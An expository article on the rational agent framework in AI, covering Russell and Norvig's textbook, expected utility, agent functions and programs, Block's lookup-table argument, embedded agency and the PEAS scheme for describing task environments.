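# The Rational Agent Framework in Artificial Intelligence

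## Where the idea of a rational agent came from

The rational agent framework is a way of defining artificial intelligence (AI) and organizing research in it. It defines the field as the design of agents, which are systems that perceive their surroundings and respond with the action expected to score best on a standard set from outside. Its best-known statement is the university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, who later directed research at Google, published the first edition in 1995. More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted it by the second edition in 2003, and over 1,500 were using it twenty years later.

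An *agent* is anything that perceives its *environment* through sensors and acts on it through effectors such as wheels, screens or valves. A *percept* is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and the *percept sequence* is everything the agent has perceived so far, in order. The *performance measure* is the designer's external standard for scoring the sequence of states the environment goes through. For a machine that vacuums floors, a designer might score the state of the floor over an eight-hour shift and deduct something for electricity and noise. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook's first edition, insist on an external standard because some agents could not evaluate their own work and others would delude themselves about it.

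For each percept sequence it might receive, a rational agent takes the action that it can expect to do best on the performance measure, given that evidence and whatever knowledge its designer built in. Rationality depends on the expected result rather than the actual one. In the chapter's example, a man on the Champs-Élysées sees an old friend across an empty street and starts to cross, and a cargo door falls from an airliner at 33,000 feet and kills him. Crossing was still rational, because he could not have foreseen the door. A pedestrian with radar for falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational. However, ignorance does not excuse an agent that could have informed itself. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking has no percept of the approaching truck, but looking first was an available action with a better expected result.

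### Expected utility

Decision theory, the branch of economics and statistics that deals with choice under uncertainty, gives "expect" an exact meaning. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} P(s\mid a,e)\,U(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $e$ the evidence so far, $s$ runs over the possible outcomes, and $U(s)$ is the utility of each. A rational agent picks the action with the largest total.

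Suppose a driver has a plane to catch and two routes to the airport. The motorway gets her there with an hour to spare (utility 100) unless there is a jam, in which case she misses the flight (utility 0). The back roads never jam but are slow, so she reaches the gate with minutes left (utility 80). If she thinks the chance of a jam is 10%, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, which beats 80. If she then hears of roadworks and raises her estimate to 30%, the motorway's expected utility drops to 70 and she should take the back roads. Her best choice changes once she believes the chance of a jam is above 20%, even though her preferences stay the same.

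The 80 means that the driver would be indifferent between a certain dash to the gate and a gamble with an 80% chance of arriving comfortably and a 20% chance of missing the plane. Much of the theory explains where such numbers come from. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this reasoning its standard form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They considered an agent that can rank any two gambles and does so consistently, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, never reverses their order, and no outcome is so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, and its choices determine that function except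 for its zero point and unit. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in work that appeared in 1931, had already shown how to recover both an agent's utilities and its degrees of belief from its preferences among bets. The probabilities in the formula are therefore the agent's own. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this is why perfect rationality does not require omniscience.

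### Four ways of defining the field

Expected utility theory was well established by the time AI began, but few early AI researchers would have described their work in its terms. In the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig sorted definitions of AI from eight textbooks by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure success against people or against an ideal.

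| | Measured against people | Measured against an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Thinking humanly: model the mind | Thinking rationally: follow the laws of logic |
| **Behaviour** | Acting humanly: pass the Turing test | Acting rationally: build rational agents |

Alan Turing proposed acting humanly as the standard in 1950. A computer passes his test if a person asking it written questions cannot tell whether the answers come from a human. To pass, it would need to handle language, store knowledge, reason and learn, and Russell and Norvig credit Turing with a test that covers most of the field. But they argue that imitation is the wrong goal. They point out that engineers made progress on flight once they stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics.

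The "thinking humanly" approach requires a theory of how people think, which has to come from introspection or experiments. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took this approach with their General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s. They wanted it to solve puzzles the way people do, so they compared the trace of its steps with the steps of human subjects on the same puzzles. This kind of work became cognitive science, an empirical study of people. Early authors often confused its claims with claims about engineering. They argued that an algorithm was a good model of human thought because it performed well, or that it performed well because it was a good model of human thought.

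The "laws of thought" approach goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, patterns of argument that yield true conclusions from true premises. By 1965 programs existed that could in principle solve any solvable problem stated in logical notation. But Russell and Norvig note that informal knowledge is hard to state in logic, particularly when it is less than certain, and that a problem with a few dozen facts can exhaust any computer's resources unless it has guidance about which reasoning steps to try first.

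They chose the remaining option, acting rationally, for two reasons. First, it is more general than the laws of thought, because correct inference is only one way of arriving at a good action. Sometimes an agent must act even though nothing is provably the right thing to do, and some good actions involve no inference at all. For example, pulling a hand back from a hot stove by reflex usually works better than deliberating first. Second, rationality suits scientific work better than human likeness because its standard is clear and general, whereas human behaviour is the product of a complicated and largely unknown evolutionary history. The first reason seems hard to dispute. The second holds only once there is a performance measure, which the framework leaves the designer to supply.

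### Goals, logic and the knowledge level

Aristotle also wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. A doctor, for example, does not ask whether to heal. People work backwards from the end to something that would bring it about, then to something that would bring that about, until they reach a step they can take now. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver used much the same procedure some 2,300 years later. But knowing the goal is not enough to choose an action when several actions would reach it, or when none is sure to. Antoine Arnauld described a quantitative rule for such cases in the seventeenth century, and John Stuart Mill, and later Ramsey and von Neumann, continued this line of thought.

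For its first three decades, AI mostly followed Aristotle's approach and left Arnauld's to economists. Russell and Norvig suggest that this was partly because rational decisions were so complex to compute, and partly because AI researchers and control theorists had different mathematical tools. Control theorists were already designing systems to maximize an objective over time, an aim close to that of the rational agent framework. But they relied on calculus and matrix algebra, which suit problems with a fixed set of continuous variables. AI researchers used logic and symbolic computation, which let them work on language and planning problems that control theorists' methods couldn't handle.

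John McCarthy, one of the organizers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where AI got its name, first set out the logical approach in full in *Programs with Common Sense*. The paper dates from a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. McCarthy described a hypothetical program, the Advice Taker, that would hold general knowledge of the world as logical axioms and deduce from them what to do. He showed how a few simple axioms would let it plan a drive to the airport to catch a plane. The program would also accept new axioms while running, so it could become competent in new areas without anyone rewriting it. In the *Discussion of the Paper*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said it belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", a publication that the statistician I. J. Good had recently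 proposed, and complained that its philosophical assumptions were unclear.

Russell and Subramanian reduce the logical definition of rationality to the rule that an agent should take an action if it is convinced that the action is certain to achieve one of its goals. Under this rule, the driver with the plane to catch should take the back roads, however small the chance of a jam on the motorway, because only the back roads are certain to get her there. If the back roads also carried a slight risk, the rule would select neither route. McCarthy knowingly set practical matters aside because he thought a young field should first establish what a program could work out in principle. Russell and Subramanian want a different foundation, but they concede that he was probably right about those early years.

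Two decades later, Newell restated the logical view in *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Researchers argued constantly about how a program should represent knowledge, and a survey of the field with some eighty replies had found no consensus on any question of substance. Newell proposed to separate knowledge from its representation. Engineers already described a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to programs that manipulate symbols, and could work at one level while ignoring the ones below. Newell added the *knowledge level* on top. A system described there has a body that can act, some knowledge and some goals, and no further structure. Its behaviour follows from what he called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will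 lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People use this kind of description daily, as when someone says a friend will fix the car because he knows about cars. Later authors usually cite the fuller journal version of the same title (Newell, 1982).

The principle contains no notion of a *best* action, so Newell added auxiliary principles. If two actions both reach a goal, both are acceptable, but an action that serves two goals is preferable to one that serves only one. He also allowed preferences to resolve conflicts between goals and calculations of expected value to handle uncertain outcomes. He recognized that decision theory and game theory had already taken this approach, but he did not believe it led to a principle that would always determine what to do. In his view, a utility function gives a complete answer only by assuming a full set of preferences covering every combination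 of circumstances, when the aim was to explain how knowledge of the world connects actions to goals.

That objection is only partly right. In the airport example, news of the roadworks changes the decision while the utilities stay fixed, so the theory does give knowledge a role in decisions. But somebody must still rank every outcome that matters, including ones nobody has thought about, and Newell was right that this is a lot to assume.

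### Reflexes and probabilities

One of two challenges to the logical view in the 1980s came from researchers who doubted that competent behaviour needed explicit reasoning. Russell and Subramanian cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) and Philip Agre and David Chapman (1987) for the position that a system can do the right thing without separate faculties for planning or reasoning. The example of the hand on the hot stove best supports this position, because the right response depends on the current percept and has to come fast. Their work belongs to what Russell and Norvig call the situated movement, which studied agents embedded in real environments with continuous sensory input.

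The psychologist Kenneth Craik had made the opposing case in 1943. He argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can use it to try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise. Catching a plane seems to call for such a model, since a driver who considered the back roads only after seeing a traffic jam would often be too late. Neither example shows how much an agent can do by reflex alone, which plausibly varies with the environment.

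The other challenge was uncertainty. A logical agent needs facts, but experts in fields such as medicine mostly have inconclusive evidence. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that diagnosed blood infections, shows how AI researchers dealt with this in the 1970s. Its builders interviewed specialists and wrote about 450 rules based on the interviews. The program performed as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. To represent uncertainty, the builders invented "certainty factors", a method of calculation that seemed at the time to match the way doctors weighed evidence. Probability theory was the obvious alternative, but it looked unworkable because a complete table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion entries.

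According to Russell and Norvig, Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) did the most to change this, after Peter Cheeseman's 1985 article "In Defense of Probability" had reopened the argument. Pearl's tool was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node, with arrows running to it from the variables that directly influence it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of those direct influences, and multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete set of values for the variables. If none of the 30 variables has more than three direct influences, the tables need at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers, few enough for an expert to supply or a program to estimate from data.

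Probabilities represent beliefs, but choosing an action also requires utilities. Pearl, Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman promoted *normative* expert systems, which choose according to decision theory rather than copying the steps of a human expert's thinking. Designers of these systems work out what follows from the evidence, whereas MYCIN's builders had asked what specialists do. Russell and Norvig describe a 1991 case in which a leading authority on lymph-node disease scoffed at such a program's diagnosis. Its creators suggested that he ask for an explanation. The program listed the main factors and showed how several symptoms interacted, and the expert changed his mind. One anecdote is weak evidence of accuracy, but by the early 1990s such programs performed at the level of expert physicians in several areas of medicine. Microsoft later put similar diagnostic systems into Windows.

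### What the agent definition settled

By 1994, AI had a logical tradition, a reactive one focused on fast behaviour, and a revived decision-theoretic one, each with its own idea of what intelligence consists of. The agent definition gave them a common test. Russell and Subramanian wrote in 1995 that what matters in the first instance about an agent is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". A logical planner, a set of reflexes and a Bayesian network with utilities can all control the same robot, and a designer can compare them on the same performance measure in the same environment. Whether an agent should reason at all becomes an engineering question whose answer depends on the task, since a reflex is enough to pull away from a hot stove but a trip to the airport takes planning.

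Russell and Norvig's definition goes further than Newell's. Newell also described agents without reference to their machinery, but he defined them as having goals and knowledge and acting because of them. Russell and Norvig note that an agent need not represent its goals internally; the goals may only describe the measure by which outsiders will judge it. The definition can therefore include Brooks's robots, whose builders could accept the framework without conceding anything about internal reasoning.

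The idea of a rational agent also changed how researchers thought about planning, learning and vision, which had become separate specialities with their own measures of success. Within an agent, each is judged by whether it improves the agent's actions. Learning, for example, gives the agent a better idea of how the world works, which leads to better strategies. Building whole agents also revealed mismatches between the specialities. Cameras and microphones never deliver perfectly reliable information, so a planner connected to real sensors needs a way to handle uncertainty, which planning researchers working alone could ignore.

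The definition is broad enough to include a clock, a degenerate agent whose percept sequence is always empty and which does the right thing by moving its hands. Russell and Norvig accept this because they intend the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. A more serious difficulty is that working out which action has the highest expected utility takes time, so no machine can always find it. Simon and Good had raised this problem long before. Russell and Norvig acknowledge it in their opening chapter but keep perfect rationality as a working hypothesis because it is a good place to start the analysis.

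### The textbook's editions

Russell and Norvig's textbook has appeared in four editions, in 1995, 2003, 2009 and 2020. For the second, they rewrote every chapter and credited control theory, game theory, economics and neuroscience as sources of the field. They also noted the field's rapid progress in planning, where algorithms had gone from plans of dozens of steps in 1995 to plans of tens of thousands. By then, David Poole and colleagues and Nils Nilsson had also taken up the agent perspective, in separate textbooks published in 1998.

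Pearson published the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* on 28 April 2020, with a 2021 copyright date. Russell and Norvig (2020) brought in specialists such as Ian Goodfellow for new material on deep learning, and widened the definition of an AI system to cover agents that may be uncertain about what the people they serve want. The framework's outline changed little, and in the Global edition the chapter on intelligent agents has the same four main section headings as in 2003. The introduction gained a section on the risks and benefits of AI.

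There is no sign so far of a fifth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. Pearson still listed the fourth edition (2021) in June 2026, and its most recent release of the book, the Global Edition (2024), is also the fourth edition.

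## The agent function and the agent program

Russell and Norvig judge an agent by its behavior, but an engineer has to write a program that produces that behavior. The *agent function* is the abstract mapping from every possible percept sequence to an action. The *agent program* is the code that runs on a particular machine and produces such a mapping. The distinction matters because a mapping can be well defined, and even computable, when no program on the available machine can produce it.

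### The vacuum world

Russell and Norvig introduce both terms with an imaginary world small enough to describe completely. It has two squares, A on the left and B on the right, and a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. It can move left, move right or suck up dirt. Clean squares stay clean, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The designer awards one point for each clean square at each time step.

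One simple agent function is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Part of its table looks like this:

| Percepts so far | Next action |
|---|---|
| [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| [A, Clean] | Right |
| [B, Clean] | Left |
| [A, Dirty], [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Clean], [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| … | … |

If the robot's life lasts three steps, there are 4 percept sequences of length one, 16 of length two and 64 of length three, so the full table has 84 rows. Each row can hold any of the three actions, which makes 3<sup>84</sup> possible agent functions, or about 10<sup>40</sup>. A program of three lines implements the one above:

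```
if the square is dirty, Suck
else if the location is A, move Right
else if the location is B, move Left
```

Russell and Norvig claim that no agent can expect a higher score than this program under these rules, and they leave the proof as an exercise. They give the robot a life of 1,000 steps, for which the table would need about 10<sup>602</sup> rows, while the program would still have three lines. The program is short mainly because it uses only the latest percept, and partly because a dirty square calls for the same action in either location.

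Most of the table covers percept sequences that the robot never encounters. The robot can start in eight ways, because it can be on either square and each square can be clean or dirty. Over three steps from those starts, a robot running the three-line program encounters only 18 of the 84 percept sequences. For instance, it never perceives [A, Clean] twice in a row, because it leaves A as soon as it perceives that A is clean. The other 66 rows could hold any actions without affecting the score, so at least 3<sup>66</sup> agent functions do equally well. An agent function therefore describes what an agent would do in situations it never reaches, as well as what it does.

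### The formal definitions

Russell and Subramanian made the distinction exact. Time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let $\mathbf{O}$ be the set of percepts that the agent can receive at one step and $\mathbf{A}$ the set of its actions. A *percept history* assigns a percept to every time step, and $O^t$ is the part of that history up to time $t$, in other words the percept sequence so far. Writing $\mathbf{O}^t$ for the set of all such sequences, an agent function is a mapping

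$$f:\mathbf{O}^t\to\mathbf{A},\qquad A(t)=f(O^t)$$

The action at time $t$ can depend on anything the agent has perceived up to then, but on nothing later. It may be a null action, which the agent produces while it is still deciding what to do.

An environment $E$ consists of a set of states, an initial state $X_0$, a transition function $f_e$ that gives the next state, and a filter $f_p$ that determines what the agent perceives:

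$$X(t+1)=f_e(A(t),X(t)),\qquad O(t)=f_p(X(t))$$

In the vacuum world, a state records the robot's position and the condition of both squares. Suppose the robot is on A, A is clean and B is dirty. The filter delivers [A, Clean] and leaves out the dirt on B, the agent function returns Right, and the transition function puts the robot on B. The agent function and the environment between them fix the whole history of states, which Russell and Subramanian write as $effects(f,E)$. The designer's utility function $U$, which plays the part of the performance measure, scores that history:

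$$V(f,E)=U(effects(f,E))$$

A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face averages $V$ over the possible environments, weighting each by its probability.

None of this mentions a machine yet. An *architecture* $M$ is a fixed interpreter that runs an agent program for one time step. Given the program $l$, the program's current internal state $i$ and the latest percept $o$, it returns the next internal state $i'$ together with the action $a$:

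$$(i',a)=M(l,i,o)$$

The program $l$ comes from $\mathcal{L}_M$, the finite set of programs that the machine can run. The agent function takes the whole percept sequence, but the program receives only the latest percept, so the agent must keep anything it needs to remember in its internal state.

To find the function that a program produces, start the program in its initial state, give it the percepts one at a time and note the action at each step. Doing this for every possible percept sequence would fill in a complete table, and that table is the agent function $Agent(l,M)$. Each program produces exactly one function on a given machine. But many functions have no program that produces them, so Russell and Subramanian define the set of those that do:

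$$Feasible(M)=\{f \mid \exists\, l\in\mathcal{L}_M,\ f=Agent(l,M)\}$$

### Why a computable function may not be feasible

A function is computable if some program *eventually* returns the right output. For the function to be feasible, the output has to arrive at the right time step, and the machine can execute only a finite number of instructions in each step.

Suppose the three-line vacuum program runs on a processor so slow that it takes two steps to reach a decision. When the robot first perceives [A, Dirty], it does nothing, and it sucks one step later. The code is unchanged, but the first rows of the table now contain null actions, so the slow robot has a different agent function and a lower score. On even slower machines, an action may respond to a percept from much earlier in the sequence.

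Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer playing tournament chess against grandmasters. The ideal agent function would always select the move that maximizes expected points. It is easy to write a program that searches every line of play to its end and then makes the best move. However, this program does not implement the ideal agent function, because it would still be searching when the flag on its chess clock fell and it lost the game. The flag's fall is also a percept, but the program does not respond to it.

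Memory also limits which agent functions a machine can implement. A machine with $n$ bits of storage can hold at most 2<sup>n</sup> different programs. The three-step vacuum world has 3<sup>84</sup> agent functions, or about 2<sup>133</sup>, so a machine with 100 bits could implement at most one in nine billion of them, however fast it ran. This matters little in the vacuum world, where a three-line program does as well as any of them. In harder environments the best function is usually infeasible, so Russell and Subramanian look for the best one inside $Feasible(M)$.

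### Tables and compact programs

The first edition of the textbook uses a humbler agent, the square-root key on a calculator. Its percepts are keystrokes that represent a positive number $x$, and its action is to display a positive number $z$ whose square equals $x$, accurate to 15 decimal places or so. That sentence specifies the whole function without listing any of it. Russell and Norvig print the start of the table (1.1 gives 1.048808848170152) beside a program that uses Newton's method. The program starts with the guess $z=1$ and repeatedly replaces it by

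$$z-\frac{z^2-x}{2z}$$

until $z^2$ is close enough to $x$. For $x=2$ the guesses run 1.5, 1.41667, 1.414216, and the fifth is accurate to more than 15 decimal places. Engineers and schoolchildren used printed tables of square roots until the 1970s, when calculators made them unnecessary.

In principle, a designer could build any agent as a table. The program would store the percept sequence so far, look it up and return the action in that row. But a table for chess would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, or 10<sup>154</sup>, and the observable universe contains fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A table for driving would be far larger. A single camera that takes 30 frames a second, each of 640 × 480 pixels with 24 bits of colour, produces about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits in an hour. The number of possible hour-long recordings is 2 to that power, which has about 240 billion digits. Russell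 and Norvig round this up to 250 billion. No machine could store the table, no designer would have time to write it, and no agent could learn it from experience. Even where a table is small enough to build, as in the vacuum world, the format doesn't help the designer decide what to put in the rows.

Russell and Norvig see the main challenge for AI as getting rational behaviour from a "smallish program", and they believe the field can do for intelligent behaviour in general what Newton did for square roots. The analogy is optimistic, because Newton had an exact specification to work from and nobody has a comparable one for driving a taxi.

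The distinction between function and program lets a designer settle what an agent should do before deciding how it should work. Russell and Subramanian define the value of a program $l$ running on machine $M$ in environment $E$ as the value of the agent function it produces, $V(l,M,E)=V(Agent(l,M),E)$. In the vacuum world, an 84-row table and the three-line program therefore have the same value if each runs on a fast enough machine, so an engineer can choose between them on resource use alone.

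The distinction also separates faults in the program from faults in the function. Suppose the designer starts to deduct a point for every move. The three-line program now does badly, because the robot keeps moving between two clean squares. The code has no bug and still implements the same function, but that function is no longer rational under the new measure. A better function would stop the robot once it had seen both squares clean. A program for it would need some memory, since the right action for the percept [A, Clean] would depend on earlier percepts.

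### Block's lookup table

If rationality belongs to the agent function, then a table that returns the best action in every row is as rational as any reasoner. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that such a system need not be intelligent. On his view, which he called *psychologism*, two systems could match in all their actual and potential behavior, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. In the framework's terms, the two systems would have the same agent function but different agent programs.

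Block's example is a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. Block imagines that a very large team lists every conversation in which a given party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. An interrogator then types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it carries on like this until the hour is up.

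Such a machine would pass the Turing test, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess. Block also extends the example beyond conversation. A robot's senses could have a finite resolution without making the robot less intelligent, so programmers could in principle list every possible stretch of experience and a suitable response to each.

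The objection that the table is too big to exist does not answer Block, because he was attacking a definition on which intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The objection is still a good defence of the Turing test as practical evidence. Block's own rough estimate of the table's size is 10<sup>1500</sup> strings of sentences. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how much information a region of space and time can hold and transmit. His later summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the longest test that a memorizing machine could pass at a few seconds.

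One could instead make efficiency part of the definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that, for a lookup table, is the logarithm of the number of entries divided by the table's size in bits. A table of replies to every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words scores about 10<sup>-400</sup>. Block answered a similar idea from Newell and Simon, who had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. He replied, it seems rightly, that anyone who adds such a condition has already accepted that internal processing matters.

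Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rules out a table written by people because it would only convey their thinking. Suppose a crowd of actors prepares a reply to everything the interrogator might type next, and the machine plays back the one that fits. The interrogator is then talking to an actor with a slight delay. If the actors work two, three or fifty turns ahead, it is hard to say at what point the interrogator stops talking to them.

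The table could also come from a computer model of a mind, which McDermott thinks we should treat as possible, at least if we set aside conscious experience. Software could automatically convert that model into a table covering one hour of conversation, which he estimates would have about 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes. The table would be an optimized version of the original program, and anyone who granted mental states to the original should grant them to the table. This weakens Block's appeal to intuition but may not defeat it. Someone on Block's side could answer that the thinking took place while the software was working out the entries, and that the finished table only records it.

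In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine has no intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, whatever its internal processes.

This dispute matters less to Russell and Norvig than to a defender of the Turing test. In the first edition they remark that it isn't enough to say that a table-driven agent can't be intelligent. They want to understand why an agent that reasons can do better, and their explanation is the list of practical failings above. Block's machine does show that the right agent function is not sufficient for thought, in his sense of the word, but it doesn't show that a designer should score agents on anything other than their behaviour. And because such tables cannot exist, any real machine that behaves well over a wide range of situations must be doing something more compact than looking up answers.

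The question has come up again with language models. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many classes in the philosophy of AI begin from psychologism. *Representation in large language models* (2025) considers whether the models are lookup tables filled in by training, and finds this highly implausible in the cases it discusses. Part of the reason is that tables do not generalize. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12.

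### Agents inside their environments

Russell and Subramanian's definitions separate the program and its internal state from the environment's state. The program and the environment interact only through percepts, which the environment sends to the program, and actions, which change the environment's state but never the program.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that real agents have no such boundary between themselves and their environment. They call agents that have one "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter that weighs every computable environment consistent with its percepts and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI stands outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, and has to be larger than the environment it reasons about. A real agent is smaller than its environment and is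 made of the same kind of parts. It can't hold a complete model of the world, it may meet copies of itself, and it can alter its own machinery. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already noted that the environment can also spy on such an agent, manipulate it or damage it. It credits Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring with extensive earlier work on the subject.

The dualistic picture fails in a world with two AIXI agents. AIXI assigns probabilities only to environments that are *lower semicomputable*, which roughly means that a program could approximate their probabilities ever more closely from below. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, AIXI itself is not computable in this sense, so the first AIXI does not consider any environment that contains a second one. Any proof that AIXI performs well therefore does not apply here if it assumes that the true environment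 is one AIXI considers.

Feasibility answers part of this objection. Because Russell and Subramanian's agent runs on a finite machine that takes time to compute, their framework already allows for an agent much smaller than its world. The framework can also include the robot's body, since a designer can count a worn wheel or a flat battery as part of the environment's state. But the architecture has to be a *fixed* interpreter. If somebody overwrites the robot's memory halfway through its life, the machine is no longer running $l$, and there is no $Agent(l,M)$ left to evaluate. Treating the memory as part of the environment does not help, because the program would then be part of the environment too.

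Treating an agent as separate from its environment is an excellent approximation for a chess computer or a floor cleaner, because nothing in a chess game or a dirty room reads or rewrites the agent's code. It is a poor approximation for a program that can edit the disk that stores its own code, or that has to deal with others who can run a copy of it to predict what it will do.

### What counts as an agent

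Russell and Norvig could also reply that they use "agent" as a tool for analysis, which can cover even a clock, and never claimed to have found a natural boundary between agents and other things. The third edition of their textbook adds the example of a calculator. It could be described as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the percept sequence "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. In their view, AI deals with systems that have significant computing resources and face nontrivial decisions, and both criteria are matters of degree.

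Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and colleagues wanted a firmer criterion, and in *Discovering Agents* (2022) they propose a causal one. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. They also derive a procedure for detecting agents from data about how a system responds to such changes. In Russell and Subramanian's notation, the test is to alter the transition function $f_e$ and see whether this changes the agent function $f$.

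A clock fails the test because its hands would move in the same way whatever effect they had. A calculator fails too, as does the three-line vacuum program. If someone rewired the robot so that Left and Right were swapped, it would find A clean, output Right, run into the wall and repeat this indefinitely. A robot that learned the effects of its own moves would soon correct the mistake, so it would pass.

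A system can thus be rational without being an agent. The three-line program is perfectly rational in its own world by the textbook's definition, but by the causal test it is not an agent, at least when taken by itself. It might well be one when taken together with the engineer who would rewrite it after the rewiring. The causal test is an improvement if the aim is to find out whether a system's behaviour depends on its consequences, but the analyst must still decide what counts as part of the system.

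## Describing a task and what makes it hard

Russell and Norvig use the term *task environment* for an environment together with the performance measure applied in it. They advise agent designers to first specify the task environment as fully as possible under four headings: performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors (PEAS). The first edition of their textbook called actuators *effectors*.

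### The automated taxi

The textbook's main example is a taxi with no human driver. Russell and Norvig chose it partly because there is no limit to the new combinations of circumstances that a driver can meet. Their description of the task runs roughly as follows:

| Performance measure | Environment | Actuators | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, fast, legal, comfortable trip; maximum profit | Roads, other traffic, pedestrians, customers | Steering, accelerator, brake, signal, horn, display | Cameras, sonar, speedometer, GPS, engine sensors, keyboard |

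To fill in the table, the designer has to make decisions that a phrase like "drive a taxi" leaves open. The qualities in the first column conflict, since a faster trip may burn more fuel and frighten the passenger, so the designer has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The designer must also choose where the taxi will work, and a more restricted environment makes the design problem easier. The taxi might have to drive on rural lanes or twelve-lane freeways, and on the left in Britain or Japan. Snow is rare in Southern California but not in Alaska.

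The 1995 edition used a scheme called PAGE (percepts, actions, goals, environment), which PEAS replaced in the second edition. The heading "goals" was misleading because Russell and Norvig meant the designer's standard for judging the agent. An agent also either reaches a goal or misses it, whereas safety and comfort come in degrees. The taxi's entry hardly changed, but the new heading, "performance measure", made it explicit that the entry was an external score.

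Naming the devices instead of the percepts and actions also showed where the agent ends. In the PAGE table, the actions of a medical diagnosis system include treatments. In the PEAS table, its actuator is a screen that displays treatments, so somebody else has to give them. But Russell and Norvig did not apply the new headings strictly. They list the sensors of a satellite image system as "color pixel arrays", which are percepts.

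A task can be hard even if it doesn't involve the physical world. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt can rely on constant lighting and a known kind of part, and it has only two actions, accept and reject. A program that selects news for readers and sells advertising space has to understand language, learn what each person wants and change its plans when a news source goes offline.

### Seven properties of a task

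Russell and Norvig classify task environments by a list of properties, which they expect to determine much of the agent's design. The list grew from five properties in 1995 to seven in the third edition, and some of the names changed.

| Property | Example of the first kind | Example of the second kind | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully or partially observable | Chess | Poker | "Accessible or inaccessible" in 1995 |
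| Single-agent or multiagent | Crossword | Chess | Added in 2003 |
| Deterministic or nondeterministic | Crossword | Backgammon | "Stochastic" replaced "nondeterministic" in 2003 and 2009 |
| Episodic or sequential | Spotting defective parts | Chess | "Nonepisodic" in 1995 |
| Static or dynamic | Crossword | Taxi driving | Unchanged |
| Discrete or continuous | Chess | Taxi driving | Unchanged |
| Known or unknown | Solitaire | A new video game | Added in 2009 |

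An environment is *fully observable* if the agent's sensors always detect everything relevant to its choice of action. A chess player sees the whole board, but a poker player cannot see opponents' hands. Relevance depends on the performance measure, so changing that measure can make the same sensors inadequate.

Whether a task is *multiagent* depends on which objects the designer treats as agents. A taxi could treat another car as a moving object governed by physics. Russell and Norvig's test is whether the other car's behaviour is best described as maximizing a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. Chess is a purely competitive multiagent task. Driving is partly cooperative, because every driver gains from avoiding collisions, and partly competitive, because only one car can occupy a parking space. Competition can also make it rational to act at random, so that opponents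 cannot predict what the agent will do.

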